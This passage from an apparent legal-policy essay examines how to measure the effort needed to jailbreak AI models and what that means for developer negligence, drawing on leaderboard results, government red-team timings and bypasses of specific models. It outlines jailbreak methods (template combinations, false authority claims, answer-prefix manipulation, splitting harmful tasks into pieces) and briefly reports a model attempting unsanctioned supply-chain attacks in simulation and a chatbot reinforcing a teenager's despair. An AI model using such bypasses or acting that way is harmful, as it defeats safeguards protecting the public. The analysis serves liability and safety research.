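The correction for near-duplicates then raises the cost if the working jailbreaks resemble one another. Timm and colleagues treat a model with ten different working jailbreaks as more exposed than a model with ten that are all versions of one technique. They measure the resemblance between two jailbreaks by dividing the number of techniques the two share by the number that appear in either, leaving out any that every candidate contains. If the correction doubles the cost, the invented estimate becomes $108.

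This correction is open to question. Someone drawing at random from this pool is as likely to draw one of ten near-copies as one of ten originals, so the similarity would not slow them down. The correction makes more sense as an allowance for attackers with other pools, who might lack the one idea that works. To that extent, the result measures how exposed the model is more than it predicts what any attacker would spend.

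When no candidate works, the formula would give an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues report a lower bound. Suppose 1,000 random candidates all fail. The true share of working jailbreaks could still be about three in 1,000, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of 1,000 failures in a row. An attacker would then expect to try about 333 candidates to find one that works. On this basis, they put the cost at more than $14,200 wherever they found no working jailbreak, assuming that a universal jailbreak exists.

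That bound depends heavily on how much testing they did. If they had tried 10,000 candidates without success, the bound would have been about ten times as high, even though the model was the same. The bound is also on the average effort, so a lucky attacker could need far less. If every attempt has the same chance of success, roughly one attacker in ten succeeds within a tenth of the average effort.

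For Grok 4.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, FAR.AI has published three different costs.

| Cost | How the attacker tests candidates | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| $24 | In three stages, as FAR.AI did | Total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found |
| $206 | On eight requests, then on 103 if the candidate passes | Expected spending to find and confirm one universal jailbreak, corrected for near-duplicates |
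| $954 | On 103 requests every time | The same as the $206 figure, but without the quick first test |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists the $24 figure and a figure of $58 for all subject areas together. The overall figure is higher partly because a jailbreak that works in several areas counts only once. Both figures are averages, so 63 jailbreaks at $58 each imply a total search cost of about $3,650.

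Timm and colleagues prefer the more elaborate estimate of $206 partly because a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, not dozens. But that doesn't explain why it is so much higher than the $24 estimate, because someone who drew candidates at random and tested them exactly as FAR.AI did would also expect to spend about $24 before finding the first jailbreak. The increase probably comes mostly from correcting for near-duplicates and treating borderline candidates more strictly. For example, a jailbreak that worked on exactly 75% of requests in FAR.AI's testing counts as a success in the $24 estimate, but the formula behind the $206 estimate gives it only a little over a one-in-three chance of passing the final test.

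The estimate rises from $206 to $954 because the more expensive attacker wastes about 100 attempts on every bad candidate, while the other usually discards it after eight. Grok's safeguards are the same in both estimates. Timm and colleagues call safeguards weak if the cost is below $500 and moderate from $500 to $5,000, so Grok's cyber safeguards are weak by one estimate and moderate by the other. A legal threshold of $500 would have the same problem unless it also specified how the attacker searches.

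Other settings also change the dollar amounts. A stricter confirmation test needs more requests, up to 441 in the range that Timm and colleagues tried, and the cost rises roughly in proportion. Surprisingly, the cost falls when a jailbreak must work on a larger share of requests to count as universal, mainly because confirming it takes fewer tests. The four models stayed in the same order throughout, so the method is much better at ranking models than at estimating the dollar cost for any one of them.

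Mistakes in judging the answers also affect the estimated price. Timm and colleagues used automated judges, which missed 11.4% of the successful cyber jailbreaks that human reviewers identified in a sample. If the judges miss successes at the same rate for every jailbreak, a jailbreak has to work on about 85% of cyber requests to be recorded as working on 75%. Some universal jailbreaks would then go uncounted, and the estimated cost would be too high. All the other units have the same problem, because someone has to decide what counts as a success before anyone can measure the effort it took.

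None of the three figures includes wages, the cost of building FAR.AI's software or the risk of losing an account. An attacker without that software could spend far more, and an expert like the one in FAR.AI's test could spend less on queries. The price per attempt also depends on what the developer charges, so halving its API prices would halve the query cost of jailbreaking its model without any change to the safeguards.

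### Expert hours

Measuring effort in hours of expert work captures much of what the dollar estimates leave out. An expert can read a refusal, guess which safeguard caused it and try something different, whereas the FAR.AI attacker only works through a fixed pool. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Xander Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. The time also varied by subject, from five hours for biological misuse to ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute's testers eventually broke every system they tried.

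Hours are also easy to compare with the time the developer could have spent on its own testing. Even seven hours of attacker effort is not a complete defence, since a day of expert time is a small expense for a company that trains frontier models.

The main weakness of this unit is that it depends on the expert. A team that broke last year's version of a model may start with a good idea of where the new one is weak, and it may bring software that took months to write. A bypass that takes that team seven hours could take a capable newcomer seven weeks. To compare two models fairly, a tester would need people with similar experience who had not already practised on one of them.

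Chance also affects how long a bypass takes. Suppose one team breaks a model once, after seven hours, and its chance of success was the same in every hour. The average time for such teams could plausibly be anything from about two hours to more than 250. A report that a model "took seven hours" therefore means little unless several teams tried. The report should also include the teams that failed, because averaging only the successful ones makes the model look easier to break than it is.

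### Skill and access

Skill and access have no natural unit. A tester can record that an attack required a programmer, a biologist or someone with the model's weights, but cannot add that requirement to an amount of compute, such as 400 TFLOPs. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, assigns points to such requirements so that they can be added together, while most jailbreak research only describes them.

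Access to a model can determine whether an attack succeeds, even when the attack requires little computation. An attacker who lacks a hosted model's weights has to prepare an optimised suffix on some other model. Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this by preparing suffixes on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and trying them on a larger Qwen3 model. The suffixes succeeded on only 15% of requests, and more computation hardly helped after the first few steps. Measuring computation alone would have missed the protection that the lack of access gave the larger model.

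A complicated attack shows that the attacker had skill, but its complexity is a poor measure of the skill required, because a simpler attack might also have worked. In the *Fair ASR* tests, sets of five or eight fixed templates succeeded on about 90% of requests on average, more than most of the automated attacks that used a second AI model.

A measurement of skill should also specify whether it covers the skill needed to find a jailbreak or to reuse one. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, warns that people with little skill could keep reusing one fixed attack string indefinitely, because nobody can patch copies that have already been downloaded.

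The most direct way to measure skill would be to recruit people with different backgrounds, give each the same time and tools, and report how many in each group succeed. This would be slower and more expensive than an automated search, and would need careful supervision if the requests were dangerous. But it would come closest to measuring the number of misusers, which is used in the Hand formula. If 30 out of 100 people with no technical training got past a filter within an hour, a court would learn more about the number of misusers from that result than from a cost of $24, $206 or $954.

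## How much effort does it take to bypass today's models?

Published figures for current models come mostly from automated searches and small teams of experts, and they vary widely. Researchers got past the safeguards of one large open-weight model in about fifteen minutes, using a jailbreak copied from social media. Against two of the best-defended hosted models, a search through 1,500 combinations of known techniques found nothing that worked reliably.

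### Known techniques against four models

The broadest comparison is the AI Security Leaderboard. Timm and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June 2026 and the other three models in the week of 13 July. They prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subject areas (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Half were technical requests that stated no motive but had little innocent use, and the other half made the harmful purpose obvious. They first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 requests and then on all 72. It had to succeed on 75% of the 72 to count as universal.

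| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists | 0 |

The counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert assembled half as many jailbreaks. Against Gemini, 1.8% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 46% of the expert's, which were not tailored to any particular model. Knowing which techniques tend to work also removes much of the difference between Gemini and Grok. The expert would need only two or three tries against Gemini, about one more than against Grok, even though Gemini looks almost five times as hard to break.

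The gap between the weaker and stronger models is hard to state as one number. Dividing $14,200 by $58 gives about 245, but the $58 is the average amount the search spent, while the $14,200 comes from a more elaborate cost formula. Applied to all four models, with biology left out, the formula puts the cost of bypassing Grok between $102 (chemical) and $206 (cyber), and Gemini between $307 and $581. Depending on the subject, the two stronger models cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to bypass as Grok, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini.

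F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), a security vendor's monthly review, also put Fable 5 at the top of its August security ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. The ranking measures how vulnerable models are, not how much effort an attack takes.

Some requests did not need a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues also sent each request ten times in plain form, to imitate a user who keeps asking. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. No model answered a request whose harmful purpose was obvious. If one of Grok's answers led to harm, xAI could hardly argue that the attacker needed sophistication to get it.

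### Why biology held

In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. One likely reason is that developers filter biological requests more heavily. xAI's system blocked about 82% of the plain biological requests before Grok 4.5 generated anything, but none of the cyber or explosives requests. Google's system blocked about 99% of the biological requests and none of the others.

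Blocking requests this early is neither necessary nor always enough to make a model hard to jailbreak. OpenAI's system stopped only about 1% of the chemistry requests at this stage, yet no jailbreak was universal for GPT-5.6 Sol in chemistry, presumably because the model's training or a later filter stopped the rest. xAI's system stopped 39% of the chemistry requests, but chemistry was still the easiest subject in which to break Grok, according to the formula.

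The biology result is also less certain than it looks, because the automated judges missed a third of the successful biological attempts in the human-checked sample, compared with 11.4% in cyber. If they missed a third of the successes for every jailbreak, even one that worked on every request would score only about 67% and fail the 75% test. The miss rate must vary somewhat, because the judges recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology from the expert's combinations on the older Grok 4.3. But they may have missed some on the newer models.

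The expert's combinations produced none in biology for Grok 4.5, but in the other four subjects they produced about as many as for Grok 4.3 or more. xAI therefore seems to have fixed the weakness in biology between versions but not those in the other subjects.

### Experts who adapt to the model

The Leaderboard excluded attacks that adjust to the target's responses, but the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts asking an unnamed chatbot for help with anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom program to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The team had also recently gotten hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

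The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* likewise reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. By contrast, FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed combinations produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any subject. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's test, and AISI could not verify the final version, so the update may explain some of the difference. The rest probably comes from the experts' ability to adapt.

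Six hours of expert time is also fairly cheap. AISI pays its staff, apart from senior leaders, up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times. At that salary, six hours of one person's time costs roughly £500, far below the Leaderboard's $14,200 bound for a random search. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated adaptive attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

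According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's earlier figures of ten minutes and seven hours both came from tests for biological misuse, on models released six months apart.

However, those two figures measure different kinds of effort. In the first test, the expert found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, so the ten minutes roughly measure how long it takes to reuse an attack. The second test required a new jailbreak, which took seven hours to discover. Someone who obtained that finished jailbreak might also need only ten minutes. The comparison is better evidence that the second developer had dealt with the attacks already in circulation, roughly as one would expect of a careful developer. AISI adds that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

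The time needed to bypass safeguards also varies a great deal among models of the same age. Davies, who leads the red team, said in December 2025 that the latest models from different providers took between 30 minutes and five hours to bypass. The five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harms, mentioned earlier, came from a single model. Its developer evidently knew how to build stronger safeguards and had concentrated them on biological misuse. That looks bad for the developer if someone is hurt by another kind of misuse. But AISI says subjects with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend without getting in the way of honest users, which would partly excuse the difference.

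AISI thinks these differences come mostly from how much developers invest in safeguards, not from how capable their models are. In a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, models' scores on a standard capability test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). This is decent evidence that greater capability alone does not make a model secure. It is weaker evidence that investment matters, because the competition did not measure it. But AISI has worked with several of the developers on their safeguards, and the two versions of Grok fit its explanation, since the newer one improved in only one subject.

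### Results since July 2026

Newer bypass timings for the best-defended models are scarce and may remain so. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote in September that AISI would reportedly not get to test new models from either company. Three days later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) described a test AISI ran before that model's release. AISI turned off the cyber filters to see what the model would attempt on its own, so the test did not measure how long a bypass would take.

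More recently, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (9 November 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests sent directly. When they used the same short piece of text every time, it complied with up to 99.4%. A developer that tested only direct requests would have thought the model very secure.

FAR.AI had found much the same weakness in DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, and *Security Stress Test* reports how long each of three bypasses took the attacker.

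| Bypass of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for the previous model | 15 minutes | 100% |
| Claim of special authority | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Manipulation of the start of the model's answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The quickest bypass worked at least as well as the one that took ten times as long. DeepSeek also had the best chance of stopping it, because someone had already posted it on social media as a way to bypass the company's previous model, and it still worked unchanged. FAR.AI ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have added a filter.

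### How hard developers look

Developers spend much more looking for jailbreaks than these attackers did. OpenAI wrote in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that it had used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time (measured in equivalents of an older chip, Nvidia's A100) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At the rental price of $2 an hour assumed earlier, that would cost more than $1.4 million. OpenAI also used human testers, and said it would keep searching after release and fix the jailbreaks that people reported.

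Such a large search is good evidence of care, but a court would also want to know what flaws it found and how quickly OpenAI fixed them.

Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found one. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic put a less restrictive version online for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. Four of them got answers to all eight test questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

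Nearly all the hours in a contest like this come from people who fail, which weakens any claim a developer might make in court that its safeguards withstood thousands of hours of attack. The 3,700 hours average about 11 for each of the 339 participants, so the winner with the universal jailbreak may not have needed much longer than AISI's experts did. The total is more useful as a sign of how few people can bypass the safeguards. Only about one participant in 85 answered all the questions, even though all of them had chosen to enter a jailbreaking contest.

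### The price of a copied book

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study of copyrighted books, shows that a dollar figure can mislead without a record of what the attacker got for the money. The researchers tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. If that worked, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers had tried enough random variations of the instruction. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were as follows.

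| Model | Variations needed to start | Cost of continuing | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | $1.37 | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | $8.16 | 70.3% |

GPT-4.1 was the cheapest because it refused to go on after the first chapter. Claude was the most expensive partly because it kept going for 480 requests and produced nearly the whole book. A court that saw only the costs would conclude that OpenAI's safeguards were the weakest of the four, although its model gave up the least text. The number of variations is a better guide here. (The costs leave out the search for a working variation, which Ahmed and colleagues describe as cheap.)

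Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by these results. Most of their experiments, which covered 13 books, recovered 10% of a book or less. Still, models from two of the four companies reproduced most of a famous novel for less than $10 without any jailbreak. Under the Munich court's reasoning in the song-lyrics case, the developer would probably be responsible for a copy produced by such a simple request.

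On 9 September 2025, the researchers told all four companies what they had found. When the 90-day disclosure period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. A developer that had been warned but whose system was still vulnerable would have trouble calling a later extraction unforeseeable, however many attempts it took.

### Was better protection feasible?

The Leaderboard is good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could have had stronger safeguards in July 2026. Two competitors had them at the time, and a plaintiff could offer either as the safer alternative design. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already run defences against these attacks.

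xAI and Google might reply that Anthropic and OpenAI had spent more than a year on those defences, and that a rival cannot reproduce them overnight. That reply is less convincing when the comparison is with their own products. Both companies already blocked most biological requests before the model answered, and blocked none about explosives. A plaintiff hurt by an explosive could ask why, and the companies could not answer that they lacked the technology.

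They could answer that the filter would have burdened honest users too much. The Leaderboard doesn't have the data to test that claim, because it records how often each model complies with harmful requests but not how often it refuses legitimate ones. Anthropic's system blocked all 360 plain harmful requests before Fable 5 answered, but a filter that blocked every question about chemistry or computer security would do equally well on that test. A court applying the Hand formula would need to know how many chemists and security engineers the stronger safeguards turn away.

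The Leaderboard also does not show how much harm the weaker safeguards allow. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help someone cause harm. AISI found that its own universal jailbreaks extract information almost as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would provide. This suggests that many of the answers would be correct, but a plaintiff would still have to prove that the answer that led to the injury was.

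Comparing developers also cannot show that the best of them is careful enough, because AISI has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has reported testing. A developer that matched the leaders in July 2026 would have a strong argument, based on industry practice, that it had been careful, but a small team of experts might still have bypassed its model's safeguards in a working day.

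## When does attacker effort give the wrong answer about fault?

Safeguards that withstand experts for a working day usually reflect more care than safeguards that fail in a minute. But someone may post the experts' method online the next morning, and the person who got through in a minute may be a distressed teenager who never meant to bypass anything. In two of the seven difficult cases below, attacker effort fails as a measure of fault because the output adds nothing dangerous or the user is not an attacker. In the other five, it still works, though usually only after a correction.

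### Someone publishes the jailbreak

Suppose a researcher spends three weeks finding a universal jailbreak for a hosted model and posts it online. Three days later, a teenager pastes it in, gets working malware and damages a company's computers. In court, the developer will cite the three weeks of expert work it took to find the jailbreak, and the company will cite the few seconds it took to reuse it.

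Each figure is relevant to a different period. The three weeks help show whether the developer should have found the weakness before Monday, but they have little bearing on whether it should have fixed it by Thursday, when anyone could use it.

Anthropic has published a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, with separate scores for "discoverability", which is how easily an attacker can obtain a technique, and "ease of weaponization", which is how easily they can turn a known technique into a running attack. A technique gets zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find, and full marks if it is public. Posting a jailbreak can therefore raise its discoverability score from zero to full marks overnight, although the model hasn't changed. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body,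 proposed a rating system in November 2026 that also considers how easy a jailbreak is to deploy.

A court would also have to decide when the developer was on notice. If notice began only when somebody at the company learned of the jailbreak, companies would benefit from ignoring reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of the model giving step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) all exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products, which leave no room to describe the jailbreak method.

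Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability is part of the reason. They cannot show that this explains xAI's silence, and an understaffed inbox would look the same from outside. Either way, it would make more sense to treat a company as having notice from the time it would have known about the problem if it had a working reporting channel and someone watching the public forums.

This rule is harder to apply when someone sells the jailbreak privately. A buyer then needs the purchase price and a few seconds to reuse it, and the developer may have no way of knowing about the jailbreak until the misuse shows up in its logs. Secrecy agreements can also keep a developer from learning of a weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks related to weapons, but the terms forbid the finders to discuss them. It is unclear whether a finder may warn another developer whose model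 has the same weakness, and it would be unfair to treat that developer as if it had been warned.

Once on notice, the developer needs some time to respond. Google has said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. How long a fix takes probably varies a lot, but delay can do great harm. If the posted jailbreak lets in 200 misusers a day and each causes $5,000 of expected harm, the total is $1 million a day, and a fix that takes 30 days instead of three allows an extra $27 million of harm. A careful developer might install a crude temporary filter while it works on a better one, though blocking only the posted wording would seldom be enough.

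With these dates attached, the measure survives. Reuse cost replaces discovery cost once the developer has had a reasonable time to respond.

### Attacks get cheaper

Suppose nobody publishes anything. A model released in January holds out against human experts for a week. The developer leaves the safeguards unchanged, but by October a free AI agent can break the model in ten minutes. In November someone uses the agent to do so and causes harm.

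Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how this happens. They retrained 22 open-weight models to remove their refusals, then used AI attackers against 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings. The attackers used four methods that imitate human persuasion and had up to 25 tries at each harmful request. Models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a standard multiple-choice test of general ability, were better attackers. Success against a particular target depended mostly on the gap between the two models' scores. The median curve across the targets was:

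**logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79**

Here logit(p) means ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and the gap is the logit of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's. Against a target that scores 80% and has the same safeguards each time, an attacker that scores 60% would succeed on about 8% of requests, one that scores 80% on 31%, and one that scores 90% on 65%. No attacker in the study scored much above 62%, so the 31% and 65% figures assume that the pattern continues at higher scores.

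Newer work supports the same conclusion. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that its authors later updated, describes a 2026 experiment in which reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke other models through conversation, with an overall success rate of 97.14%. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an AI agent that could rewrite its own attack program found strategies that worked across five families of models.

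However, the same curve predicts that people will do worse as target models become more capable. Human hours per jailbreak could therefore keep rising on new models while an AI attacker needs only minutes, and a developer that reported only the human hours would be choosing the more flattering figure. Four early Llama models also resisted far better than the curve predicts, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to unusually strict safety training. So a developer can slow the decline, though in one family the strict training also made the models refuse some harmless requests.

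A court could judge the safeguards as they stood in January or in November. For a hosted model, older cases on products that a manufacturer can still fix favour November, when the attack happened. The developer's best argument, that it cannot prepare for tools that do not exist yet, holds for January but not for November, when the tool had been available for a month. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out.

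The same progress also makes testing easier. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker at OpenAI that finds more successful attacks than human testers do and reliably breaks the company's models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. The attacker looks for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions placed in material that an AI agent reads, so the results may not carry over fully to jailbreaks. But if AI makes weaknesses easier for attackers to find, it makes them easier for the developer to find too, which lowers the developer's burden in the Hand formula.

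A cost-to-jailbreak figure needs a date because new tools can make attacks cheaper. A developer that still relies on January's figure in November without retesting has not taken reasonable care, but one whose safeguards were defeated by a tool released the day before probably has. Developers of open-weight models cannot update copies that people have already downloaded, so they have to allow for cheaper future attacks when they decide whether to publish.

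### The likely attackers are experts

If a well-funded group pays a chemist and a programmer to spend a month getting past a model's safeguards, and obtains help with a chemical weapon, the amount of effort is a weak defence for the developer, who should have expected skilled and determined attackers. The same month of professional work would be a strong defence if the output were a phishing email.

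Such attackers exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, partly to design explosive devices, and Timm and colleagues cite nation states' use of AI models in cyberattacks.

The cost of a bypass matters only relative to what the attacker can spend and hopes to gain. FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 for the best-defended models is a lot of money for a curious student but a modest expense for a gang that expects to steal $1 million.

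The same applies to the number of attempts. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would break a model's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts succeeded independently at those rates, an attacker would have a 50% chance of breaking the safeguards within about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. Few casual users would try 50 times, but a group that wanted a weapon would, unless the developer noticed and closed its accounts.

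Nor can a developer infer from past attacks who is coming. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, argues that skilled attackers may be saving their best methods for more capable AI models. A jailbreak loses value over time because someone may patch it, but it gains value because the AI model it unlocks can do more. Suppose the chance that it still works halves every *h* months, while the ability of the models doubles every *τ* months and each doubling adds one unit to the value of misuse. The expected value of waiting *t* months is then:

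**2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/τ)**

The jailbreak's expected value is highest when *t* = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or when *t* = 0 if that number is negative. The essay takes *τ* to be about 4.3 months. If *h* is 12 months, the attacker does best by waiting about 13 months, which nearly doubles the expected value. If *h* is below about three months, the attacker does best by using the jailbreak immediately.

The result depends heavily on *h*, which nobody has measured well for jailbreaks, and many attackers are probably less patient than this.

 

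Still, a developer that has seen only amateur attacks cannot conclude that only amateurs will attack.

The developer's best argument is that experts with money may not need its model. If the group's chemist could have done the work anyway, the model added little and did not cause the harm. Anthropic's scale allows for this by distinguishing output that speeds up experts from output that helps only novices. But this argument is about the value of the output, and the month of effort doesn't support it, because people who spend a month trying to get an answer probably need it.

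Here a court should amend the measure by comparing the attacker's effort with the resources a careful developer would expect attackers in that subject area to have. The developer need not stop every government, because the burden of better safeguards still limits what reasonable care requires.

### The output adds nothing dangerous

Suppose a user falsely claims to be a teacher and gets an AI model to explain Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The user then breaks into a company that never installed the fix. Bypassing the safeguard took one sentence, but a search engine would have turned up the same explanation.

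Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate its scale for scoring jailbreaks. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same output from a present-day model scores zero for capability gain because every scanner already detects the flaw. Scoring stops there, however easy the jailbreak was. A court could sensibly also disregard how easy a jailbreak was if it gave the attacker no added capability.

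A measure of fault that considers whether the same help was available elsewhere would need a carefully chosen comparison. Timm and colleagues note that attackers whom one model turns away could look for another that will help. If "available elsewhere" included badly protected models, every careless developer could excuse itself by pointing to another. A fairer comparison would be with search engines, textbooks and models that have reasonable safeguards.

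Earlier research found that some jailbreaks make a model less capable, an effect known as the "jailbreak tax". Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the effect disappears as models improve. This weakens another argument developers might make, that jailbroken answers are too poor to be dangerous.

Easy bypasses can result from a developer's caution. Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble dangerous ones, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Someone who talks the model into answering one of these requests may get only an answer that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. A court that only counted easy bypasses might therefore conclude that the developer with the largest margin was the most careless.

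Stricter blocking may also achieve little. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, finds that adding defences to modern models may bring only marginal security gains, depending on the model and the attack, while making them refuse more harmless requests. Better evidence on this trade-off is starting to appear. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests and whether they still answer harmless ones. A court would want to see those two rates separately, since a combined score could hide a poor result on one of them.

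The injured company could answer that a chatbot does more than a search engine, because it can explain the flaw and adapt the attack to a particular target. Where that is true, the ease of the bypass matters again. But the attacker's effort doesn't show whether it is true, so effort alone fails as a measure of fault in this case. A one-sentence bypass is evidence of fault only if the output was dangerous and blocking it was worth the burden on honest users.

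### The user is not an attacker

A 14-year-old talks to a chatbot every evening for three months, at first about school and later about feeling hopeless. Early on, the chatbot encourages her to speak to an adult. She never tries to get around a safeguard, but by the third month the chatbot has begun to agree with her hopeless view of herself, and she comes to harm.

One could count her effort as zero, because she only talked, or as three months, because that is how long the safeguards took to fail. Neither figure is much evidence of the developer's fault. The parties in *Raine* similarly disagree about how to characterize a teenager's months of conversation.

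Tests designed for attackers can also miss the danger to a distressed user who sends many messages. Suppose a chatbot responds safely to 99.9% of that user's messages. Over 3,000 messages, the chance of at least one unsafe response is about 95% if the failures are independent. The risk is higher if the safeguards weaken as the conversation goes on.

Ramakrishnan contrasts two users who die by suicide. In the first case, the model starts to encourage suicide or to support the delusions behind it, and Ramakrishnan finds it plausible that the family should recover damages without proving fault. In the second, a lawyer truthfully tells the model that he is researching AI liability, and as they discuss hypothetical cases, it gives him information that he later uses. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would or should hold the developer strictly liable for the lawyer's death.

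For cases like the first, he proposes that a plaintiff should be able to reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless if the model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, or clearly falls short of the safety that people can legitimately expect. Under this rule, the 14-year-old's family would need to show how the chatbot behaved, but not how easily its safeguards failed.

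A developer could reply that some vulnerable users disguise their intentions, and that it should not have to see through every disguise. That is a fair point about the lawyer, because the model had little reason to suspect anything, regardless of how much effort the user made. But a teenager who says "it's for a story" after two months of describing her own despair has given plenty of warning.

Attacker effort is therefore the wrong measure for these users. A court should look at how often the safeguards fail in long, ordinary conversations with the kinds of people likely to have such conversations, and at what the developer did when signs of distress appeared.

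### A harmful task in harmless pieces

Someone who wants to extort money from a company asks a model how to encrypt a folder, then how to copy files to a remote server, and finally for a firm but polite payment reminder. Thousands of honest people make each of these requests. The model answers all three, and the user combines the answers into an attack.

Whether this is a jailbreak is debatable, since there is no single answer the safeguards should have blocked. The effort is also hard to measure. Typing the requests takes a minute, but dividing the task and combining the results takes skill. Software that splits a harmful task among several AI agents, which the essay on saved jailbreaks counts as a jailbreak, could do much of that skilled work for the user.

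The developer can argue, with some justification, that the user supplied the plan and the model supplied only ordinary parts. Anthropic makes a similar point about professional security work, where the same activity may be legitimate or harmful depending on who does it and with whose permission. The injured company can reply that the developer could see all three requests together. Timm and colleagues recommend that filters account for a conversation's history. *SoK* adds that an AI agent's final answer can look safe even when its planning or use of tools has been compromised, so checking only the answer may miss the problem.

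When a user spreads a harmful task over several requests, the developer's fault depends more on how much it could see than on how hard the user worked. If all the requests came in one conversation, a filter that reads only the latest message is a poor safeguard. If they came from one account over several months, the developer could connect them only by keeping and analysing many private conversations, which is a real burden on everyone else. If the user went to three different companies, none of them could see all the requests.

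Even in the easy version, most of the people making the requests may be honest. Suppose 100,000 people a year ask one model for all three things and 50 of them are extortionists. Blocking the combination would turn away 1,999 honest users for every extortionist stopped. A careful developer would look for some further sign of intent before refusing.

Attacker effort can still help a court judge fault if the court measures it across the whole task, including the work of splitting the task up and reassembling the results. Effort should count in the developer's favour only where that work also hid the attacker's purpose from the developer.

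### Two careless developers, one victim

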